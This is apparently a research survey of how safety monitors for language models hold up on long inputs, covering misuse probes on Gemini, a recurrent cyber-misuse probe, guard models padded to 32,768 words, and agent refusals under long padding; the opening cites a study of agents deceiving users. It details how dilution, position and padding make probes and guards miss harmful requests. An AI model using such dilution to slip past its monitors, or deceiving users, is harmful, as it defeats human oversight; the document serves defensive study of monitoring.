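This design doesn't carry over directly to agents, because the label describes something the agent has not done yet. Researchers could instead vary when the obstacle appears. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a message that pressured an agent to depart from its task. They chose 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user when the message came at the start. When they delayed the message to turn 2, the agent deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. Some of that drop is to be expected, because they had selected tasks on which the agent had already deceived the user.

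A similar test for detectors would place the broken tool at step 2, 6 or 10 of otherwise identical runs and train a new detector at every step. If the new detectors work only after the agent meets the broken tool, there was probably nothing to find earlier. If they work from the first step, the old detector missed a signal that was already there. Early detectors could also fail because they had too little training data, so the test needs a comparison, such as a probe that identifies the type of task from the same first-step activations.

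## Misuse probes for Gemini, trained on short prompts and run on million-token ones

The deception detectors in the previous section averaged activations over many tokens. Averaging is risky when inputs differ greatly in length, and a chat model may receive a one-line question or a million tokens of code. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes across that range. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

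### Short prompts for training, long prompts for testing

The probes read activations from one layer in the middle of the model. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that turn harmful over several messages. Each attack request had fewer than 10,000 tokens. Each example had one label for its whole text.

Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by adding code to short requests. They asked Gemini to name GitHub repositories related to each request, then filled the prompt almost to the model's context limit with code from those repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the harmful prompts similarly, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt.

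The team removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long harmful prompts from its test set because their requests overlapped with the training data. The published miss rates for probes trained on short prompts are all consistent with a final set of 231 harmful prompts, so a rate of 3.03% would mean seven misses. There were 812 harmless long prompts.

### Five pooling rules

Each probe gives every token j a score s(j) and then pools the scores into one number for the prompt.

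| Pooling rule | Score of a prompt with n tokens |
|---|---|
| mean | [s(1) + … + s(n)] / n |
| moving average | the largest E(j), where E(j) = ½ s(j) + ½ E(j − 1) and E(0) = 0 |
| attention | Σ a(j) s(j) / Σ a(j), where a(j) = exp(q · y(j)) |
| hard maximum ("MultiMax") | the largest s(j) |
| maximum of rolling means | the largest value of Σ a(j) s(j) / Σ a(j) over any ten neighbouring tokens |

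For the mean and the moving average, s(j) is the projection of the token's activation onto a direction w. The other three probes first pass the activation through a small two-layer network, which gives a vector y(j), and the score s(j) is v · y(j). These probes have several heads, each with its own v and, where the rule uses one, its own q. Training determines w, q, v and the weights of the small network.

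The moving average comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study at Anthropic of prompts about biological weapons. They trained a probe on averaged activations, then changed only how they pooled its scores. The probe did worse than the smallest language model they trained as a classifier when they took the mean of its scores, but with the moving average it beat a classifier that takes about 2% as much compute to run as the model it protects.

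A small example shows how each rule scores a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a pooled score above zero. For the attention rule, assume q · y is 5 higher on the +5 tokens than on the others, which gives each +5 token about 148 times the weight of any other token. The last column is for a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores +5.

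| Pooling rule | Request in 200 tokens | Request in 900,000 tokens | One stray token in 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean | +2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| moving average | +5.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 |
| attention | +5.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| hard maximum | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| rolling mean of ten, equal weights | +5.0 | +5.0 | −0.4 |

The mean drops below zero once the prompt is longer than 600 tokens. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because at 900,000 tokens the request raises the mean by only 0.0007. If the means of harmless prompts had a standard deviation of just 0.1, AUROC would be 50.2%. The attention rule works up to about 74,000 tokens in this example, but then it fails too, just as an attention sink with a fixed logit loses its share of attention in a long context.

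The moving average and the hard maximum both find the request at any length, but they also flag the stray token. The rolling mean avoids this because it weights all ten tokens equally, so one can't outweigh the other nine. Kramár and colleagues' version is less well protected because it weights tokens by attention within the window. If the stray token had 148 times the weight of its neighbours, the window's score would be +4.7. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also averages over a sliding window, but does so during training, so that one spuriously high score can't flag a whole exchange.

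These advantages depend on the data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a 2026 audit, compared pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens. The average AUROC was 95.2% for a probe that reads only the last token, 88.5% for the maximum over tokens and 85.3% for the mean. Dilution can't be severe in texts that short, and taking the maximum discards whatever information the model has gathered at the end.

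### A threshold from short prompts

The verdict also depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted error on a separate validation set:

error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weight

The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The validation set contained only ordinary harmless prompts and attacks, all of them short, so in practice the threshold minimised

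(50 × false positive rate + 5 × false negative rate) / 55

Under this rule, a 0.1 percentage point drop in the false positive rate offsets a one percentage point rise in missed attacks, because attacks are rare in real traffic. But the rule doesn't account for how a pooled score changes with prompt length, so a threshold that suits short prompts can be far too low or too high for long ones.

The team also trained each probe from 100 random starts and kept the run with the lowest validation error, again without using any long prompts to make the choice.

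### Misses and false alarms at 900,000 tokens

The table gives the results on the test set. The last row is for an attention probe that the team also trained on long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
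| attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| attention in training, hard maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| hard maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| maximum of rolling means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The mean and attention probes fail as the example predicts. They miss nearly all long attacks and flag almost no harmless long prompts, because so much ordinary code pulls every score down. The hard maximum with 20 heads catches every long attack, but it also flags 82% of harmless prompts, which makes it useless as a filter. The 82% figure comes from a single training run, and results for probes with a hard maximum varied widely between runs.

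Kramár and colleagues chose the maximum of rolling means for their later experiments. A variant that used rolling means in training and a hard maximum afterwards had a slightly lower overall error, but its results were less certain.

Pooling by a maximum can also cause false alarms in much shorter inputs. Switching the linear probe from the mean to the moving average raised the share of harmless conversations about security that it flagged from 8% to 75%. A single message that sounds like an attack is enough to trigger a false alarm, even if the rest of the conversation makes its purpose clear. The selected probe flagged 11% of these conversations.

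Dilution affects prompted models as well as probes. When the team prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to classify the text, it missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

### Why false alarms don't simply add up

The first section's false-alarm estimate for a maximum assumed that harmless tokens cross the threshold independently. On that assumption, if each token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing, 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts trigger a false alarm. The selected probe flags only 1.23% of the longer prompts, which would require a chance of about one in 73 million per token.

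The results suggest that false alarms are not independent from one stretch of a prompt to the next. The moving-average probe flags 1.01% of short harmless prompts. If those prompts have at most 10,000 tokens, the long prompts are at least 90 times as long, and independent false alarms would make the probe flag at least 60% of them. It flags under 14%. For the selected probe, the same calculation predicts at least 47%, but the actual rate is 1.23%. Most false alarms therefore probably come from particular kinds of request or code, so another hundred thousand tokens of ordinary code add few.

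The hard maximum with 20 heads is the exception, which may be due to its number of heads. If the scores of harmless tokens follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 scores lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. The probe adds up the maximum from every head, so a rise of 1.6 standard deviations per head becomes 16 with ten heads and 32 with 20. This fits the published results, in which the same design with fewer heads flagged only 7.76% of the long harmless prompts.

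In this account, every token keeps the score it would have in a short prompt, and only the pooled score rises. A threshold that increases with prompt length could correct for that. The mean probe is harder to fix, because dilution leaves almost no gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in which to set a threshold.

### How much of the token-level signal survives

In the results table, the mean and moving-average probes share the same design and training, as do the attention probe and one of the hard-maximum probes. Each pair differs only in the pooling rule, the threshold and possibly the choice of training run, so comparing the two probes comes close to isolating the effect of the pooling rule. The share of long attacks missed falls from 99% to 2% in one pair and from 88% to zero in the other.

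Some of that improvement comes from flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones. But the moving-average probe flags 98% of harmful long prompts and 14% of harmless ones, a gap that would not exist if its direction no longer separated the two. The evidence is stronger in an earlier version of the analysis, where Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which led to higher thresholds for flagging a prompt.

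| Probe, with the stricter threshold | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, moving average | 18.10% | 4.76% | 4.19% |
| attention in training, hard maximum in use | 24.13% | 2.16% | 3.82% |
| maximum of rolling means | 16.71% | 9.96% | 0.37% |

The second probe's false alarm rate on long prompts falls from 44% to under 4%, and it still catches 98% of long attacks. But it misses many more short attacks, a problem that could be avoided by using a stricter threshold only for long prompts. So probes trained on short prompts can separate most harmful long prompts from harmless ones once the pooling rule and threshold suit the length. The original failure seems to come mainly from pooling, and much of the signal in the individual tokens seems to survive.

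One reason to be careful with this conclusion is that the causal mask guarantees part of the result, because a request at the start of a long prompt has the same activations as in a short one. Only requests placed later test whether the signal survives a long context, and the team doesn't report results by placement. Still, even if all seven of the selected probe's misses involved later requests, it would have missed only 4.5% of them, assuming the three placements were equally common.

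The surrounding code is a more serious problem. The team chose repositories related to each request, so a request for help with an attack may appear among hacking tools, while an ordinary coding question appears among ordinary code. A probe that takes the maximum score over the whole prompt could then flag the tools and miss the request. Running the same long prompts without the requests could rule this out, but the paper doesn't include that test.

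The long attacks also seem easier to detect. With the stricter threshold, the probe that uses a hard maximum misses 24% of short attacks but only 2% of long ones. The long prompts use different requests, which may be more obvious, but the extra code could also be raising the scores. Either way, a low miss rate on long prompts doesn't prove that each request scores as high there as it would alone.

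Kramár and colleagues did not measure how token scores change with position in the context. One could place the same request after 0, 10,000, 100,000 and 900,000 tokens of unrelated code and compare its token scores with those of harmless requests at the same positions. This would help distinguish an offset shift from a direction change. The 100,000-token test would also add a measurement between 10,000 and 900,000 tokens, where a probe's accuracy might fall gradually or all at once.

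### The cost of training on long prompts

The direct solution is to train on long prompts, which works well for the attention probe. Its misses on long attacks fall from 87.88% to 1.34%, with little change on short prompts. The probe could therefore represent a suitable rule all along, but short prompts provided little training signal for learning one. In the earlier example, each request token would need about 9,000 times the attention weight of each other token, instead of 148 times, for the request to get half the total weight at 900,000 tokens. In a 200-token prompt, this change would raise the request's share only from 99.3% to 99.99%.

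Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The difficulty is moving the data. The width of Gemini's residual stream isn't public, but at 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the activations from one layer take up about 8 megabytes for 1,000 tokens and 8 gigabytes for a million. The team could load the entire training set of short prompts into the accelerators' memory once, but long prompts required smaller batches and a custom system that kept swapping data in and out.

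The extra compute matters most when a team wants to try many designs. Kramár and colleagues also tested about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. It was trained on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to score the designs, so this is weaker evidence that a design found on short prompts alone will work on long ones.

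Running a trained probe on a long prompt takes comparatively little compute because the model has already produced the activations. Even an attention probe needs to store only two running numbers per head.

Training on long prompts may not be worthwhile here. The selected probe missed 7 of 231, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%, and the low end is close to the long-trained probe's 1.34%. The long-trained probe's rates also don't fit the same numbers of test prompts, so the team probably tested it on a slightly different set.

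### A recurrent probe trained on long agent runs

Reflection AI trained its Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors the company's Beam model, on long conversations, which is more expensive than training on short prompts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 52,387 conversations, mostly runs in which an agent uses tools. The median length was 18,600 tokens and the longest had about 221,000. A language model divided each conversation into passages, such as one request or one action, and labelled them separately, producing about a million labelled passages.

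Iris replaces a fixed pooling rule with a small recurrent network. It keeps a state of 128 numbers and updates each one at every token:

state(t) = (1 − g) × state(t − 1) + g × c

The network computes both the gate g and the new value c from the current token's activation. If g were always one half, the update would be the moving average above, which has a very short memory. A learned gate can stay close to zero through thousands of tokens of routine output and open when something relevant appears.

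Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with other probes trained on the same labels and with monitors that read the text. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation runs.

| Monitor | Harmful passages detected | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| probe that reads each token separately | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
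| attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

Iris's 20-point lead over Kimi K3, a large open-weight language model, therefore comes from finding the harmful passages. The two are nearly equal at deciding whether a run contains any harm. Iris also flags more harmless passages, but it still leads when the two are compared at equal false positive rates. Its partial AUROC, which covers false positive rates below 10% and is 50% for guessing, was 88.4%, compared with 78.1% for Kimi K3.

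Most of the passages labeled harmless that Iris flags are in harmful runs. It flags 21% of such passages in those runs, but only 0.8% in runs without any harm. Its state may stay high after a harmful request. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since the team inspected some of these flagged passages and found that many did seem harmful.

The attention probe has the lowest partial AUROC of the three, at 78.6%, even though it was trained on the same long runs. Its score at each token is a weighted average over all the tokens so far. A harmful passage that follows 50,000 harmless tokens may barely raise this average, and a high average may fall only slowly after the passage ends. The probe that scores each token separately avoids both problems and reaches 83.5%, although its only memory is what the model's activations contain.

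The probe needed a label for each passage to locate the harm. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same recurrent design with one label per conversation, partial AUROC on harmful requests fell from about 90% to between 60% and 65%, while partial AUROC on whole conversations rose by about one percentage point. Training on single labels, as the Gemini team did, may therefore be enough for deciding whether to block a prompt, but not for showing a reviewer which part of a million tokens caused the alarm.

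### Results by length for Iris

In the synthetic part of the test set, Iris became less accurate at finding harmful passages as the amount of preceding text grew, as did the other probes and the language models. Iris had the highest estimated accuracy at every length. Only 29 runs reached 128,000 tokens of preceding text, so the estimate there is imprecise. Later passages also differ in content from earlier ones, and Alfano and colleagues don't attribute the decline to length alone. The decline in the text monitors' accuracy suggests that late passages may be harder for any monitor to judge.

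The evidence on false alarms covers longer inputs. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, Iris flagged 18 (0.56%), compared with 1.62% for the attention probe. Even if all 18 were among the 339 sessions in the longest group, Iris would have flagged only 5.3% of that group. The harmless sessions extend well beyond the 221,000 tokens seen in training, but the harmful runs do not, so there is no measurement of how many attacks Iris would miss in a million-token session.

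## Guard models and refusals tested at growing context lengths

Besides probes, many developers run a guard model, a separate language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They also expect the main model to refuse harmful requests by itself. Guard models and refusals can both become less reliable as the input gets longer. The most detailed evidence on guard models comes from *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which tested 13 open-weight guards.

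### One harmful passage in up to 32,768 words

The team took short labelled prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks and padded each one with neutral text from Wikipedia. They used eight input lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. They placed the labelled passage at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of the shortest input and 0.3% of the longest.

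Lengthening the input therefore also reduces the harmful passage's share of the text. To separate the effect of length from the effect of dilution, Chen and colleagues made a second set of inputs filled entirely with copies of the harmful passage. The table shows average recall, the share of harmful inputs that the guards flag.

| What fills the space | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
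| neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

Simple subtraction gives a rough split of the 51 points, with about 33 due to dilution and about 18 due to length. With copies throughout the context, a guard has many chances to detect the harm, which could hide part of the length effect. But some inputs were longer than the models can handle, which makes the effect look more general than it is. ShieldGemma, for example, is built on Gemma 2, which has a context window of 8,192 tokens. With neutral filler, it flagged nothing at 16,384 words and above.

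The averages also hide large differences between guards. These are results with neutral filler for six of them.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Harmless inputs flagged, 256 → 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% |
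| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 7.9% → 15.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% → 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% |

Chen and colleagues list 15 sets of results because two Qwen guards appear in both a strict and a loose mode. Recall rises again at the longest inputs in Nemotron Guard V2, Nemotron Guard V3 and Llama Guard 4, although the team describes it as falling steadily in all 15 sets. WildGuard has a high rate of false alarms because about 40% of its outputs at 32,768 words didn't follow the required format, and the team counted those as wrong.

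Llama Guard 3 always kept to the format, so its errors are easier to interpret. As length grows, it flags fewer harmful inputs but also fewer harmless ones, so its scores for both shift towards "safe". This offset shift explains part of the lost recall. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, AUROC falls from about 90% to 77%. Under the same assumption, lowering the threshold until the model again flags 7.9% of harmless inputs would raise recall at 32,768 words from 14.5% to about 36%, recovering about two fifths of the loss. The rest of the loss comes from a smaller gap between the scores of harmful and harmless inputs, which changing the threshold can't restore.

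### Where in the text the harm is

At a given length, the passage makes up the same share of the text at every depth, so any difference between depths must come from position. Guards have higher recall when the passage is at the start or end of the text. For prompts, recall at the two ends was on average 6.7 points higher than at the three middle depths in 256-word inputs, and 30.9 points higher at 16,384 words. For responses, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points. The end of a prompt loses its advantage at the longest inputs, with recall dropping from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768.

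In responses, guards perform better only at the start. Chen and colleagues suggest that guards learn to look for instructions at both ends of a user's message, but mainly at the beginning of a response. The pattern also varies by model. NemotronReasoning has a 44-point gap between the ends and the middle at 8,192 to 16,384 words, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard perform well at every depth.

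WildGuard misses nearly all harmful content at these lengths, even when the harmful passage comes first. Because of the causal mask, a passage at the start has the same activations as it would in a short input. The failure must therefore arise later, when the model combines information from across the input to classify it, which makes it similar to a pooling failure.

The type of filler text has a modest effect on recall. Text on the same topic as the passage raised recall by 1.7 to 4.5 points compared with random text. In a smaller test on six guards, recall fell by 41 points in real conversations, 35 in source code and 33 in Chinese text as length grew from 256 to 32,768 words.

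### From attention to verdict

A guard reads its verdict off the last token of the input. Chen and colleagues measured three quantities in six guards: how much attention this token pays to the harmful passage, how far the model leans towards "unsafe", and how often it flags the input. The second is a difference of logits, the scores behind the model's next-word probabilities:

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

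A positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". With neutral filler, attention to the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. The margin fell in all six guards, and in several of them the median or a large part of the distribution moved towards or past zero. With copies of the passage instead of filler, neither attention nor the margin fell systematically. The 18-point length effect may therefore come mostly from guards outside this group of six.

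Attention to the passage was diluted fairly little, given that the longest inputs were 128 times as long as the shortest. The share of attention on the start marker and template changed little, so the attention on the filler came from the passage rather than from the attention sink.

With the effect of length removed, attention still correlated with margin (0.65) and margin with recall (0.83) across 48 combinations of model and length. These correlations are consistent with attention affecting the margin and the margin affecting the verdict, but they don't prove it, because some other property of the models could drive all three.

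Two interventions provide better evidence. On inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words, the six guards had a recall of 47.8%. Hiding all the filler from attention raised recall to 70.2%, while leaving the same amount of filler visible instead of the passage lowered it to 24.0%. So shortening the visible input helped only when the passage stayed in it. The remaining 24% could be false alarms, or the filler tokens could carry traces of the passage.

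The other intervention targeted a few attention heads. For each head, the team compared attention per token on the passage with attention per token on the filler:

selectivity = (attention to passage / passage length) / (attention to filler / filler length)

They kept the 5% of heads that ranked highest across all lengths, mostly in the middle to later layers. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler. The same change to random heads had almost no effect. Mostly the same heads stand out in the models that developers turned into guards, so guard training seems to strengthen existing heads instead of creating new ones.

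### Splitting the text

Since dilution is the main problem, an obvious fix is to split the input into short segments, run the guard on each one and flag the whole input if any segment looks unsafe. For inputs of 32,768 words, splitting into 256-word segments raised the six guards' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 40.2% to 78.1%.

The cost is more false alarms, as with a probe that takes the maximum over tokens.

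| Segment length | Segments in 32,768 words | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| no splitting | 1 | 15.8% |
| 512 words | 64 | 34.9% |
| 256 words | 128 | 45.4% |
| 128 words | 256 | 57.7% |
| 64 words | 512 | 75.5% |

False alarms could be more common on real documents, because the team had removed any Wikipedia passage that one of its filtering guards flagged. The six guards flag 14.2% of harmless inputs of a single 256-word segment. If false alarms are independent, a 0.36% chance of one in each of the other 127 segments is enough to raise the share of inputs flagged to 45.4%. At 1% per segment, the share would be 76%.

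Chen and colleagues limit the drawbacks of splitting inputs by choosing the segment length for each input length and rechecking only inputs that the guard first classified as safe. Averaged over all lengths, this raised F1 from 64.9% to 82.0%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. Sharpening the attention of the selective heads took less compute and had a lower false alarm rate (21.9%), but F1 reached only 76.4%. Sharpening also requires access to the model's weights.

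Some guards fail on long inputs simply because they cut them off. kNNGuard, which compares an input's activations with those of labelled examples, reads at most 256 tokens. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tested it on checking answers against a document placed at the start of the input. The limit cut off the question and answer in over 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens, and in every longer one. A new threshold or direction can't help when the model never receives the text to be judged. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that compressing the input substantially weakened refusals, so compression isn't a safe alternative.

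### Agents with up to 800,000 tokens of padding

Refusals are harder to study than guard verdicts because a model may fail at a harmful task without refusing it. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) therefore measured both refusals and task scores in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave four models simulated tools and tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, and added random tokens after the task. Most tests stopped at 200,000 tokens of padding.

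| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grows | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rise from about 5% to nearly 40% | falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fall from about 80% | falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | dip slightly, then jump near its limit | falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | very high throughout | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

Hadeliya and colleagues give two refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens, about 10% in the summary and about half the original rate in the main text. Its refusals fell a lot by either figure, but it had also stopped completing harmless tasks, so fewer refusals didn't mean that it completed more harmful ones. Only GPT-4.1-nano was tested at 800,000 tokens, where it refused less often than at 200,000 and its scores fell further.

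GPT-4.1-nano's rise in refusals isn't clearly a safety result either. Its scores on harmless tasks also halved, so the refusals may have come from a general drop in performance. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of these refusals. They accessed the models through outside services, whose own filters could also have changed the refusal rates.

Some refusals came only after the agent had called a tool. These delayed refusals were a small share overall, but they became relatively more common with long padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast. A refusal rate that counts them as successes overstates safety if those earlier tool calls do harm.

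In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, scores on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Both placements add the same amount of text, but padding after the task separates the instructions from the point where the agent starts to act. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that attention works less well across such long gaps because they are rare in training.

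These models date from 2025, and a newer one showed a much smaller change in a milder test. *CyberDualEval* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 multi-phase cybersecurity tasks and either cleared the context between phases or carried it over. Carrying it over lowered the rate of correct refusals by 3.9 percentage points and left the rate of correct compliance unchanged. The difference is too small to conclude much from, and the carried text was the agent's own earlier work rather than hundreds of thousands of tokens of padding.

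### Declining to answer for reasons unrelated to safety

Refusals can rise with context length even when nothing harmful is involved. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models an invented encyclopedia of up to 512,000 tokens and asked questions with a false premise, such as a wrong diameter for a star. A good answer corrects the figure. The table shows how often the models gave no answer.

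| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – |

The models accepted the false premise at most 8.3% of the time in any condition. Failure to find the fact does not fully explain why they declined to answer more often as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered about 73% of direct questions correctly, averaged over four text formats, yet declined to answer about 90% of the questions with a false premise. A safety test that counts every non-answer as a refusal could therefore show improvement with length even if the model had become no better at recognising harm.

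### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

A guard that checks short segments can't detect harm that appears only when distant parts of a text are combined. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models themselves detect it. The study compared 100 harmful requests stated outright in a text with the same aims left for the model to infer. The scores below are the percentage of answers that did not fully carry out the harmful request. Scores for inferred aims are averages over three kinds of inference.

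| | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| stated outright, average of 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| inferred, average of 15 models | 55 | 43 | 42 |
| inferred, GPT-5.2 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| inferred, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| inferred, gpt-oss-120b | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| inferred, Qwen3-Next-80B | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| inferred, Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 5 | 6 |

Scores drop 45 points when the model has to infer the aim of a request, even with no added text. Adding text lowers them by another 13 points, nearly all of it by 16,000 tokens. Length therefore has the smaller effect overall, though it matters a great deal for some models, such as gpt-oss-120b. Gemini 3 Flash also departs from the average on requests stated outright, where its score fell from 100 to 55.

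These scores count partial and failed answers as safe, so a model that got lost in a long text would look safer. This might explain why Qwen3-Next-80B improved. It also makes the drops in other models' scores more worrying, because those models could still carry out the requests. In a check that used harmless aims, gpt-oss-20b still inferred 95–100% of them correctly at 64,000 tokens.

More reasoning helped, especially on long inputs. With no added text, gpt-oss-120b scored 72 at its low reasoning setting and 92 at its high one. At 64,000 tokens, the scores were 12 and 63.

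### Shorter reasoning on longer inputs

Models tend to reason less when the input is long. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before mathematics and science problems and counted the tokens each model used to reason. On olympiad mathematics, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. On graduate-level science questions, it used 66% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. On the mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash used only about 14% fewer reasoning tokens and lost 2.5 points of accuracy.

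The models mostly cut the checking they normally do after reaching an answer. To show that the context itself was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model write them again. It ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of added text. It also wrote "Wait" less than half as often with the added text.

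If long inputs also shorten a model's reasoning about harm, this could explain part of the fall that Fu and colleagues found in gpt-oss-120b, though neither study tested this. Making the model reason longer may not fully solve the problem. When Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with irrelevant text, its reasoning on long inputs returned almost to normal length, but its accuracy was still 93.8%, compared with 96.1% on short inputs.

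### Length without distraction

Filler text such as Shakespeare might distract a model as well as lengthen its input. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) removed the distraction by masking the filler between the information needed for a problem and the question, so the model couldn't attend to it. The masked tokens still took up positions, which put the information and the question up to 30,000 positions apart.

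| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, short | Llama-3.1-8B, 30,000 masked | Mistral-7B, short | Mistral-7B, 30,000 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| school mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because the amount of text in view was the same as in the short version. Both models use rotary encoding, so the longer version changed the distance between the information and the question. Finding the information wasn't the main difficulty either. With visible essays as filler, Llama could still repeat the problem word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

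The distance between the information and the question explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Du and colleagues put 30,000 blank-space tokens before both, so that they stayed next to each other, and accuracy still fell by up to 20% in Llama and 17% in Mistral. The blanks carry no content, but they add terms to the softmax. When the blanks were between the information and the question, larger commercial models lost less accuracy. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on exam questions, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics.

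A simple remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from that copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the context, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy works only if the model can find the right information, which is much harder for a guard model that doesn't know what kind of harm to look for.

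The distance effect also complicates the paired test of guard models. When copies of a harmful passage fill the input, one of them is always close to the last token, where the guard classifies the input. A single passage in neutral text is usually much farther from that token. The 33 points attributed to dilution could therefore include some loss from distance. Distance probably accounts for the smaller part, at least in the six guards that Chen and colleagues studied closely. Masking the filler left the passage just as far from the last token, assuming the masked tokens kept their positions, but recall still rose to 70%, compared with about 79% for the same guards on 256-word inputs.

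## What a safety audit on short inputs can establish

A safety audit looks for harmful or dishonest behaviour in a model, usually before release. Guard models, probes and refusals can all change on long inputs, which leads to a simple argument against relying on a clean audit:

1. Some safety-relevant behaviour varies with context length.
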